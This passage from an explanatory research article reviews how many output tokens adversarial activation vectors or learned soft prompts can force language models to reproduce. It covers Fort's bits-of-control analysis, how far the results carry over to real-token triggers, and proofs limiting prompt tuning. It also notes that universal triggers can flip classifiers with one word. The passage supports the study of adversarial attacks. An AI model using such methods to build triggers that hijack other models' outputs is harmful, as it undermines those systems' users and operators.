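| Kuratov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | One learned vector | 792 |

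The two studies agree well on Pythia-1.4B. A single vector was enough for Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce 1,568 tokens of text from books, which is easier to predict than random words.

The number of tokens a model could reproduce grew nearly in proportion to the number of vectors. Pythia-160M reproduced 80 tokens from one vector and 2,016 from 32, close to the longest input it could handle. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16, which is slightly fewer per vector (448).

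Fort attributes the difference between activations and real tokens to how much information each can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits, while an activation vector in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. The vector can therefore carry about 525 times as much information, and it gave about 200 times as much control. To control one bit of output, the attacker needed 8 bits of input with real tokens and 22 with activations.

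Fort considers this a close match for such a simple theory. The comparison is encouraging but rests on one tiny model. In the abstract, Fort also describes the number of activation bits needed as remarkably constant, at about 16 to 25, although the full results include 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1.

### Which results carry over to real tokens

A vector that controls 792 tokens doesn't show that any real token could do the same, because almost no vectors correspond to tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also found a difference between adding tokens to a prompt and steering, which changes the model's activations directly. In OLMo 3 7B, the attention outputs under the two methods tended to differ more as the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens grew. The linear growth measured by Fort and by Kuratov and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about long triggers made of real tokens. No one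 appears to have repeated Fort's test with real tokens on a larger model.

Proofs that no sequence of vectors can produce a result also apply to sequences of tokens, because every token is also a vector. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves one such limit for a one-layer transformer. Under mild assumptions, there are pairs of examples that the model cannot answer correctly with any prompt, so adding tokens does not help.

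Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, extended this work to transformers of any depth. They proved that the number of separate input–output pairs a prompt can make a model memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and that every transformer has a limit that no prompt can raise, however long.

These limits matter most to someone who wants a different, exact output for each input. A universal trigger for a classifier only has to produce the same wrong label every time. This is much simpler, and for inference models a single word can be enough.
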